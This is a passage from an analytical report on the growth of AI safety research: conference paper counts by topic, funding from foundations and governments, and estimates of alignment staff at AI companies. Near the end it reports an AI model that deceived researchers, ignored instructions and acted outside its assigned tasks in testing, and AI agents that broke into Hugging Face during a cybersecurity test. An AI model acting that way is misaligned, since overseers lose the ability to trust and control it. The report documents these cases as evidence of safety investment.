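| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| AI control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
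| All other topics | 142 (6%) | 173 (8%) |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the papers in each count. The split between the two topics differs between counts because the boundary is hard to draw.

The two datasets conflict over the early years. In Silva and Oduro's data, the group of topics that includes interpretability fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Silva and Oduro put attacks on narrow vision models under reliability, which removes many of the older robustness papers from safety. Both samples are also tiny for 2020, at 34 and 26 papers, so neither is good evidence of what the field used to study.

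The counts are larger by 2025, so they are more reliable. Work on attacking or constraining models made up 60% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted that year, up from 18% in 2020. Interpretability and related work made up a smaller share than in 2020 but still grew from about 19 papers to about 417. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, went from 6 papers to 8.

### What the growth leaves out

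Silva and Oduro criticize this growth. They build on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humans. They argue that the current definition of safety does something similar, because under it some people's harm counts as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. They point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold at which racial discrimination would force the company to act.

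Researchers found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and about 1% study people. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities by name. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focus on race, 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

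Some of this follows from how they sorted the papers. They acknowledge that their rules put work on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem, which is why they separately recorded each abstract's vocabulary. Another weakness of the 11% figure is that catastrophic risk alone doesn't count as harm to people, so a paper on preventing an AI system from killing everyone could score zero.

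Their evidence is stronger where the definition should have included such papers. One safety topic, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, explicitly includes biased outputs, but none of its 91 papers has race as a substantial subject. The share of safety papers that mention harm to people rose only slightly, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025, while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

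Silva and Oduro also argue that safety research neglects the catastrophes it warns about. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk account for 28 of their papers, or 1.3%. The tracker has 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3%. Both shares are small, but conference papers are a poor place to look for this work. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints and industry reports, as well as workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where evaluation research often appears.

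### Relabelled, misclassified and missing work

Some of the growth may be old research under a new name. Silva and Oduro classify attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research and attacks on large language models as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved into safety with little change in methods. Many researchers did turn to language models in those years. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on them grew 886% between 2019 and 2024. This shift counts as growth in safety research if breaking a chatbot teaches us more about controlling powerful AI than breaking an image classifier did, which is probably true in general but not for every paper.

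The growth in safety papers doesn't seem to come from relabelled ethics work, because ethics' share of papers at the ten conferences didn't fall. Any relabelled work more likely came from reliability or general machine learning.

Authors can also add a sentence about safety to an abstract on something else. Silva and Oduro's second pass was meant to catch this, but it is the least reliable part of their method. To check it, they ran a sample through Gemma 4, a model from another family, which agreed with the original model on 85% of papers about whether safety or ethics was a main concern. Most candidates pass, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the two authors then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29.

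Classification errors matter most in the early years, when there were few safety papers. Suppose the tracker's model wrongly labeled one in every 500 other papers as safety. Then about 5 of the 9 papers counted as safety in 2019 would be errors, but only 23 of the 744 in 2025, and the corrected growth rate would be 138% a year instead of 109%. If the model instead missed half of the safety papers in 2019 and none in 2025, the rate would be 86%. Given this uncertainty, we can say little more than that the number of safety papers roughly doubled each year.

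ETO's classifier makes more errors, though they partly cancel out. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to build it, and when other researchers relabelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, in testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier marked as safety were about safety, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles. At those rates, about 12,000 of the 45,000 articles don't belong and about 8,000 that do are missing, so the true total would be around 41,000. But some of the hand-labelled articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety is much rarer in AI research as a whole, so a larger share of the articles marked there is probably wrongly marked.

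Conference counts miss forum posts and unpublished company research, so the nine control papers in the tracker are a poor measure of how many people work on control. If more of these people start submitting to conferences, the paper count will rise even if the amount of research does not.

### More papers or more research?

AI tools now make papers much quicker to write, which weakens the link between the number of papers and the amount of research. The clearest evidence comes from arXiv, the largest site for preprints (papers posted before peer review). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two.

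On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Volunteers check submissions, and those made in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and describes authors who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors for a large number of low-quality papers.

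The cap did not reduce the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. A limit on each submitter does little to restrict a research group whose members can take turns submitting, and it doesn't affect the many people who submit one paper each.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteer moderators can spare. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If that is right, some of the extra papers represent extra research, but a count of preprints can't distinguish them from papers with little substance.

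The problem is especially serious for safety because so much of the increase is in AI. Avasthi notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, or about 145% a year. (Gault reports the sixfold increase for all of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.) Safety preprints in that category could have doubled every year and still made up a smaller share of it.

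Peer review only partly protects the conference counts. The three conferences in the tracker have kept accepting 20% to 30% of submissions, so when submissions double, acceptances roughly double. The safety share corrects for this if AI tools speed up research on every topic equally. But they may speed up safety research more than most, because a typical safety experiment runs prompts through a model and scores the answers automatically, which an AI agent can do well.

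AI-written papers can explain only part of the growth, because safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 to 370 between 2023 and 2024, before most of the surge on arXiv. AI-assisted writing more plausibly explains part of the increase in 2026.

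## Adding up grants from foundations and governments

Private funders gave or promised about $0.57 billion for AI safety in 2025 and expected the total to reach about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of the 2026 money may not arrive, so a more cautious estimate is about $1.3 billion, which is still more than double the 2025 figure. By comparison, the technical headcount grew by only about 30% a year between 2022 and 2025.

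### Funding since 2014

In 2014 nearly all AI safety work took place at two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism published Seb Farquhar's estimates for the next three years: $3.28 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $9.09 million in 2017. The 2017 figure was a forecast that Farquhar called "a very loose guess", but *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, by BellardiaLemonus, later quoted it as money spent. From 2014 to 2016, spending grew by an average of 94% a year.

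Much of the later funding came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. BellardiaLemonus estimated that it donated about $80 million to reduce AI risk in 2019 and 2020 combined. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a figure of $46 million for 2023. By these estimates, the largest funder gave only slightly more in 2023 than its average of about $40 million a year in 2019 and 2020.

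Funding grew steeply afterwards. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). In September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Six months earlier, Coefficient Giving had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones.

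Anyone extending this series has to choose among several figures for the same funder:

| Coefficient Giving's AI funding, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety only | 46 | 157 | – |
| *Overview*'s analysis of grant records | 64 | – | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Public list of grants, AI fund | – | 324 | 241 by November 1 |
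| Public list, AI fund and catastrophic-risk fund | – | 409 | 287 by November 1 |

The highest figure for 2024 is almost four times the lowest. Using the same definition for both years, funding grew sixfold from 2024 to 2026, or about 144% a year. Comparing the $64 million for 2024 with the $1 billion for 2026 mixes definitions and gives nearly sixteenfold growth.

### A total for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund public project proposals, warns that many of the numbers are best guesses. The right-hand column below shows how much support each 2026 figure had on November 1.

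| Funder | 2025, $M | Expected 2026, $M | Support for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | About 527 in grants with public amounts |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No published list of safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit covering all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Over 60 raised by August |
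| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 63 recommended for named grantees |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | First round apparently decided, results unpublished |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | About 18 granted |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The $527 million for Coefficient Giving combines the $287 million on its public list with three grants missing from that list: $160 million to a new organisation, Resolution, at least $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Across all the funders, about $610 million of the expected $1.85 billion matched published grants or running totals. The other two-thirds was a plan, a target or an estimate. That doesn't necessarily make it doubtful, because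 funders often publish grants months after making them.

The cautious total of $1.3 billion uses Coefficient's own figure of $1 billion. It keeps Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels, counts only the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August, and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. It also includes $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, a figure from Manifund's grants database, Trace. Where a fund doesn't report its donations, Trace contains a best guess (Manifund, 2026).

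Manifund's estimates have already changed a lot. In an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview, which it calculated by doubling the half-year increase in a running total on Longview's website. It also expected $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later recommended more than twice that. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had materialised.

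### Double counting and missing grants

When one funder gives money to another, the same dollars can appear in two rows. In 2025 Coefficient granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors share a panel of evaluators.

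These overlaps barely affect the total. Even if every dollar from BlueDot and Lightcone Commons were also counted in another row, removing that money and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund would lower the 2026 total by $59 million, or 3%.

Adding grantees' announcements to funders' totals would cause a larger error, because it would count some grants twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces money that a research non-profit secured in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's table already includes all three funders. A total should therefore use either funders' figures or grantees' figures, not both.

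The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest source of uncertainty after Coefficient. It lists "AI resilience" as one of its three initial priority programmes. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and promised more, which led Manifund to estimate $250 million for the year. By November 1 the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants.

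Some of that money would also fall outside most definitions of AI safety, because the programme covers AI's effects on young people and defences against biological and cyber attacks as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation has given more detail about its other work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 community non-profits that will share $50 million.

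The foundation's overall figures for commitments and payments cover all of its programmes, not only safety. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, says that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

### From commitments to yearly spending

Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, rather than the year donors committed it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded a round of research grants, and Elon Musk had already committed $10 million to the programme, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Farquhar assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Counting commitments would have distorted the 2015 figure, because Musk's alone was three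 times the field's total for that year. The same problem arose two years later with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which appears in the *Timeline of AI safety* and is over three times Farquhar's spending forecast for 2017.

Most recent totals count commitments. Three of Coefficient's large grants show how much difference this makes:

| Grantee | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
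|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $70M or more | 2 years | $35M |
| Epoch AI | $68M | 3 years | $23M |
| Resolution, guaranteed part | $108M | 3 years assumed | $36M |
| Resolution, conditional part | $52M | 3 years assumed | $17M |
| Total | $298M | | $111M |

Redwood Research works on AI control, and Epoch AI collects data on AI progress. Resolution will receive the $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Its announcement doesn't specify how long the grant will last. If the full $160 million were spread over two years instead of three, it would come to $80 million a year.

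On these assumptions, the three organisations would spend about 37% of the $298 million in the first year. If all the grants began in July 2026, only about $55 million would pay for work done in 2026.

The same adjustment can be made to Coefficient's whole AI budget. Suppose every grant lasts three years and the grantee spends equal amounts each year. Spending in year t then depends on the commitments C of that year and the two before it:

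S(t) = (C(t) + C(t−1) + C(t−2)) / 3

With commitments of $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion, spending in 2026 would be $506 million, about half of the amount committed that year. If commitments then stayed at $1 billion a year, spending would still rise to $784 million in 2027 and $1 billion in 2028. Some grants are shorter than three years, which would bring spending forward, while new organisations often need time to hire and so spend less at first. The 2026 commitments are still likely to pay for much of the field's hiring in 2027 and 2028, so a headcount from late 2026 would not capture most of their effect.

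### What the largest grant pays for

Resolution, a non-profit that launched as Sequent, aims to give people good reason to believe an AI system is aligned before anyone trains a superintelligent one. It argues that AI companies mostly find problems by experiment and fix them without learning when the fixes will fail. Its founders want to combine experiments with theory, such as mathematical guarantees that a training method leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if certain assumptions hold. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, and they say all of their research bets could fail.

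Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The founding team comes from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Several research directors will choose their own projects and staff. Resolution plans to automate as much of the work as it can.

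Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. That is 7% to 13% of the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list, and the upper end would make it larger than any technical group on that list. But it won't add that many people to the field, because its founders and several colleagues already worked on alignment and it expects to recruit mostly experienced researchers. Counting its staff without subtracting them from their former employers' totals would exaggerate the field's growth.

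Resolution's cost per person is high. A budget of $36 million a year for 80 people would be $450,000 each, and $53 million a year for 40 people would be $1.3 million each. Farquhar assumed that a safety researcher at an AI company cost $300,000 a year in 2017, including overheads and computing. Resolution needs a lot of computing power for its experiments and AI agents, and it pays well above the usual rates at non-profits and universities. If other grantees spend as much per person, funding will grow faster than the number of researchers.

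Small grants can also lead to large organisations. Timaeus started with $143,000 in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, and three years later it was part of the organisation receiving $160 million. Manifund chose this example to raise money for similar grants, so it doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Public money

Manifund's total is almost entirely private money, and some government programmes also rely on private donors. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research around the world in fields including cryptography and economics. The project has more than £27 million and typically gives each recipient project between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI provides about £5.6 million of this, a fifth of the fund, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft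 and Schmidt Sciences. The fund totals about $36 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10 million for AI safety research in each of 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that $20 million, so adding the two funders' totals would count the $5 million twice. The NSF and the defence research agency DARPA now run AI Forge, which funds university work on interpretability, control and robustness. Its second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, with first applications due on November 6, 2026.

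Grant totals also leave out the government institutes that test AI models, because they pay their own staff. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. A reader of the *Overview* counted this as $20 million for 2024 because it was unclear how many years the money had to last.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of the cost. McAleese's 2025 lists have 50 technical FTEs at the UK institute and 85 non-technical FTEs at the British, American and European public bodies. At Farquhar's 2017 rate of $300,000 per person, these 135 FTEs would cost about $40 million a year. The true figure could be well above that, since the rate is out of date and testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power.

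Some public programmes are too broad to include. In 2022 the UK's main research funder announced £117 million for training doctoral students in AI, but "responsible and trustworthy AI" was only one of several priority areas. Safety researchers may benefit, but counting the whole programme would more than double the 2024 total in the *Overview*.

The funding that Manifund's table lists for Europe and Asia is private. Astralis pays for AI safety work in both regions, including China, and supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, promised €50 million over three to seven years. The European AI Office employs some of the people on McAleese's list, but it is part of the European Commission and mainly a regulator.

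Companies also donate computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. Counting all of it in 2026 would raise the expected total by 13%, and counting only one year's share would raise it by less than 3%.

### How far the field depends on one funder

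Coefficient Giving supplied 57% of the $111 million that the *Overview* counted for 2024, and 72% of Manifund's total for 2025. For 2026, it accounts for 77% of the cautious total and 54% of the expected total. The field looks less dependent on one funder in the expected total only because other funders have set high targets.

The same donors also support some of the alternatives. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds. In 2026 Moskovitz joined and provided $29 million of the $63 million the fund recommended. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. This money can be added to Coefficient's grants without double counting if it doesn't pass through Coefficient, but it makes the field more dependent on one person's wealth and opinions.

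Coefficient has tried to attract other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. The rest came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. If Good Ventures pays for four-fifths of the AI grants in 2026, it will give about $800 million. Together with the couple's money for the other two funds, that would be 45% of the expected total or 64% of the cautious one.

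A dominant funder can act quickly. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in six weeks, although a shortage of grantmakers still limits how much Coefficient can do. But a research group with no other funder may have to close if Coefficient loses interest. Resolution will start with Coefficient as its only funder, and hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

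The field lost a major funder in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency company FTX financed, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many organisations had to return grants they had received since mid-August. For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

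Much of the expected new money depends on the value of AI companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those holdings. Giving away 1% would be $1.67 billion, almost as much as Manifund expects from all thirteen funders in 2026. Resolution also describes a possible surge in donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public.

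This creates a conflict of interest, because donors may profit when the companies that safety researchers criticise do well. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient wants its AI policy funding to be independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

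AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, months after the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were valued. If those holdings lost 25% of their value, they would still be worth about $125 billion, some 3,000 times what the foundation gave away in 2025. It could afford to give far more even after that. How much it gives depends more on its priorities, its staff and how easily it can turn shares into cash than on the share price.

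Donors who already give a large part of their wealth have less room to increase that share. The *Overview* put Moskovitz's fortune at over $12 billion, and $800 million a year is almost 7% of that, before any gifts to other causes. Employees of AI companies who plan to donate may have to wait until they can sell their shares, so a weak market could reduce or delay their gifts. Grants already promised should protect the field for a while. If share prices stay low, new commitments will probably fall first, in 2027, and researchers' budgets a year or two later.

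## Gauging how much AI companies invest in alignment

Grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which could be nearly as much as all the foundations gave in 2025. The companies publish no alignment budgets, so outsiders estimate their investment from headcounts, papers, job advertisements and delayed releases. This evidence suggests that between 0.7% and 9% of OpenAI's research staff work on alignment.

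The range is so wide partly because the same people often both improve the product and make it safer. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that studies how to train models to understand what users want, respect safety limits and report honestly on what they did. The team publishes research and builds promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. A model that admits its failures is both safer and easier to sell, so it is unclear how many hours of this work to count as alignment.

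Small amounts of part-time work add up at a large company. If 2,000 researchers each spent 2% of their time on alignment, that would be 40 FTEs, the same number McAleese lists for all of Anthropic.

### Team headcounts

The table compares McAleese's company figures, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with others that have appeared since.

| Developer | McAleese, 2025 (FTEs) | Other figures |
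|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 technical | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 non-technical | More than 40, according to a reader |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 non-technical | About 200, all safety work |
| Meta | 5 technical | – |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |

The reader's figure for Google DeepMind is at least a third higher than McAleese's, but the gap for OpenAI is far larger. The 200 comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee and spoke in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups that Kolter described:

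- a safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- a preparedness team, which handles OpenAI's framework for severe risks
- an alignment team, which helps train models to follow human values
- a model policy team, which writes the rules for how models should behave
- several teams that carry out investigations

Only one of these groups works mainly on alignment, so 200 is better read as an upper limit on OpenAI's alignment staff. McAleese's 15 is closer to a lower limit, because it covers only full-time technical teams and is a year old.

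OpenAI's safety staff can appear to have shrunk or grown, depending on which of the two figures is used. McAleese's central estimate for 2022 was 20 technical staff, and McAleese's later count is a quarter lower after three years. Comparing the same 20 with Kolter's 200 instead gives growth of about 90% a year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research and engineering headcount grew by roughly 97% a year, so the figures could be used to argue either that safety staff almost kept pace with research or that they fell far behind. The 90% figure is less reliable because it compares a count based on a narrow definition with a later count based on a broad one.

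Olson's column on safety staffing also counted safety staff broadly. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Subtracting OpenAI's 200 and xAI's two or three leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, roughly twice the 80 on McAleese's two lists. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", so the 373 may include policy staff and people who moderate what users do.

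At Resolution's cost of $450,000 to $1.3 million per person, these 373 people would cost very roughly $170 million to $480 million a year, compared with the $566 million that Manifund counted from private funders in 2025. Pay at the largest AI companies can be higher than at Resolution, and their safety experiments may use far more computing power.

Much less is known about other developers. Meta's 5 FTEs are in an alignment and safety group that McAleese dates to 2025, so the group would have had little time to hire. McAleese's technical list, which misses many Chinese groups, includes no Chinese AI companies.

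### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise was unusual because it gave outsiders a number to hold the company to, and because it covered computing power, which can limit alignment research as much as staffing does.

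The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI bought later. If the company's total computing had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been only 0.7% of it by July 2026.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to The Next Web. Leike wrote then that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) remained, according to Fortune (2024). His estimate is close to McAleese's figure of 15 for 2025, though both come from outsiders.

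Kolter told the court that other teams had taken over some of the Superalignment team's research. If so, less research was lost than the team's end would suggest. OpenAI has not published a figure for computing power since the team ended, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its original promise it has kept.

### How OpenAI organises alignment work in 2026

OpenAI has continued to move safety staff into the teams that build its models. In early 2026 it closed its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere. This was little loss to alignment research because the team, despite its name, had the job of promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

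The changes that summer were more significant. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left, and Mark Chen, its research chief, told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, the former leader of mission alignment, and a former leader of AI safety teams had also left recently.

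In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was spreading the preparedness team's work across other groups. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said this would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to CTech. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told Engadget that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

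The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* criticizes OpenAI for now letting senior people inside the product teams decide whether to stop a release, and for not naming them. Under the old structure, regulators and staff at least knew which team was responsible. But researchers who work beside model developers can change a model during training, when changes are easier to make than just before launch.

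Integrating alignment work into other teams also makes headcounts less useful. If OpenAI moves ten alignment researchers into a model-training team, the number of people on safety teams falls by ten, whether those researchers continue the same work or spend all their time improving the model's coding ability.

### The share of OpenAI's researchers who work on alignment

OpenAI's total staff is easier to find than its number of researchers. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports about 4,500 employees in March 2026. This estimate assumes that between a quarter and a half of them do research. The low estimate for alignment researchers is McAleese's 15, and the high estimate is 100, which assumes that half of Kolter's 200 safety staff do alignment research.

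| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 15 | 100 |
| Share of all employees who do research | 50% | 25% |
| Total research staff | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Alignment researchers as a share of research staff | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The high case is about thirteen times the low one, mostly because the number of alignment researchers differs by a factor of almost seven, while total research staff differs only by a factor of two. A breakdown of Kolter's figure of 200 by team would therefore improve the estimate more than an exact count of OpenAI's researchers would.

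A reasonable single guess is 2.4%, or about one researcher in 40, which is the geometric mean of the two cases. Including part-time work on alignment would raise it.

OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share of all employees would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. Keeping the share at 4.4% would take about 356 safety staff, so OpenAI would have to hire or reassign about 156 people.

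### Papers, jobs, fellowships and grants

Papers show which companies take part in public safety research, but they don't reliably show how much each company invests. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most 10% of the safety papers in the conference tracker. Google DeepMind led fewer than half of the papers it appears on, so its staff may have been advisers or minor co-authors on many of the others.

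Dividing each company's papers by McAleese's figure for its team size gives 4.9 per person at OpenAI, 3.6 at Google DeepMind and 1.3 at Anthropic. OpenAI's safety researchers probably aren't almost four times as productive as Anthropic's. McAleese's figure for OpenAI may be too low, some authors probably worked outside the safety teams or have since left, and Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. When Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered papers for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they found none from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's site.

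Their study covers research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 2,157 papers with authors at five large AI companies, 383 (18%) were about safety and reliability, compared with 13% of 6,104 papers from six American universities. The companies' 18% share of papers is about five times the 3.4% share of staff that Olson counted as working on safety.

Part of that gap comes from a broader definition, which includes research on making models more reliable. Companies also have a reason to publish safety research but keep valuable methods for improving their models secret. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with only 64 papers of any kind in just over five years, so their count misses most of its research.

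Job advertisements show what a company wants its safety staff to do, and sometimes whom it would accept. For example, OpenAI advertised for researchers in agent safety (the safety of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and welcomed people whose earlier work was outside safety or alignment. Hiring people from other fields increases the number of safety researchers, unlike hiring them from a safety non-profit. But an advertisement may lead to several hires or none, so counting advertisements doesn't measure growth.

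Fellowships can make a company's research output look larger than what its staff produced. The conference tracker credits papers by Anthropic Fellows to Anthropic, just as it credits papers by MATS participants to MATS. Some fellows later join the company, so adding fellows to its staff count without checking for overlap would count those people twice.

Outside grants have exact public figures but are small. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would pay for 6 to 17 people for a year at Resolution's costs. The grant is not a reliable sign of how much OpenAI spends internally, since a company could give generously to outsiders while cutting its own teams, or do the reverse.

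### When alignment results delay a product

A delayed release can be better evidence of a company's investment in alignment than a headcount, because the company gives something up by delaying. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems and strengthened alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on August 28.

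Such a pause could cost more than the safety teams do in a year. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on training, leaving all its training computers idle for two weeks would cost about $385 million, while 200 safety staff at Resolution's rates would cost $90 million to $260 million a year. OpenAI's pause probably cost much less than this comparison suggests, because it paused only some training and could use the computers for other work.

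The clearest case came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, only a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at completing tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that in testing the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

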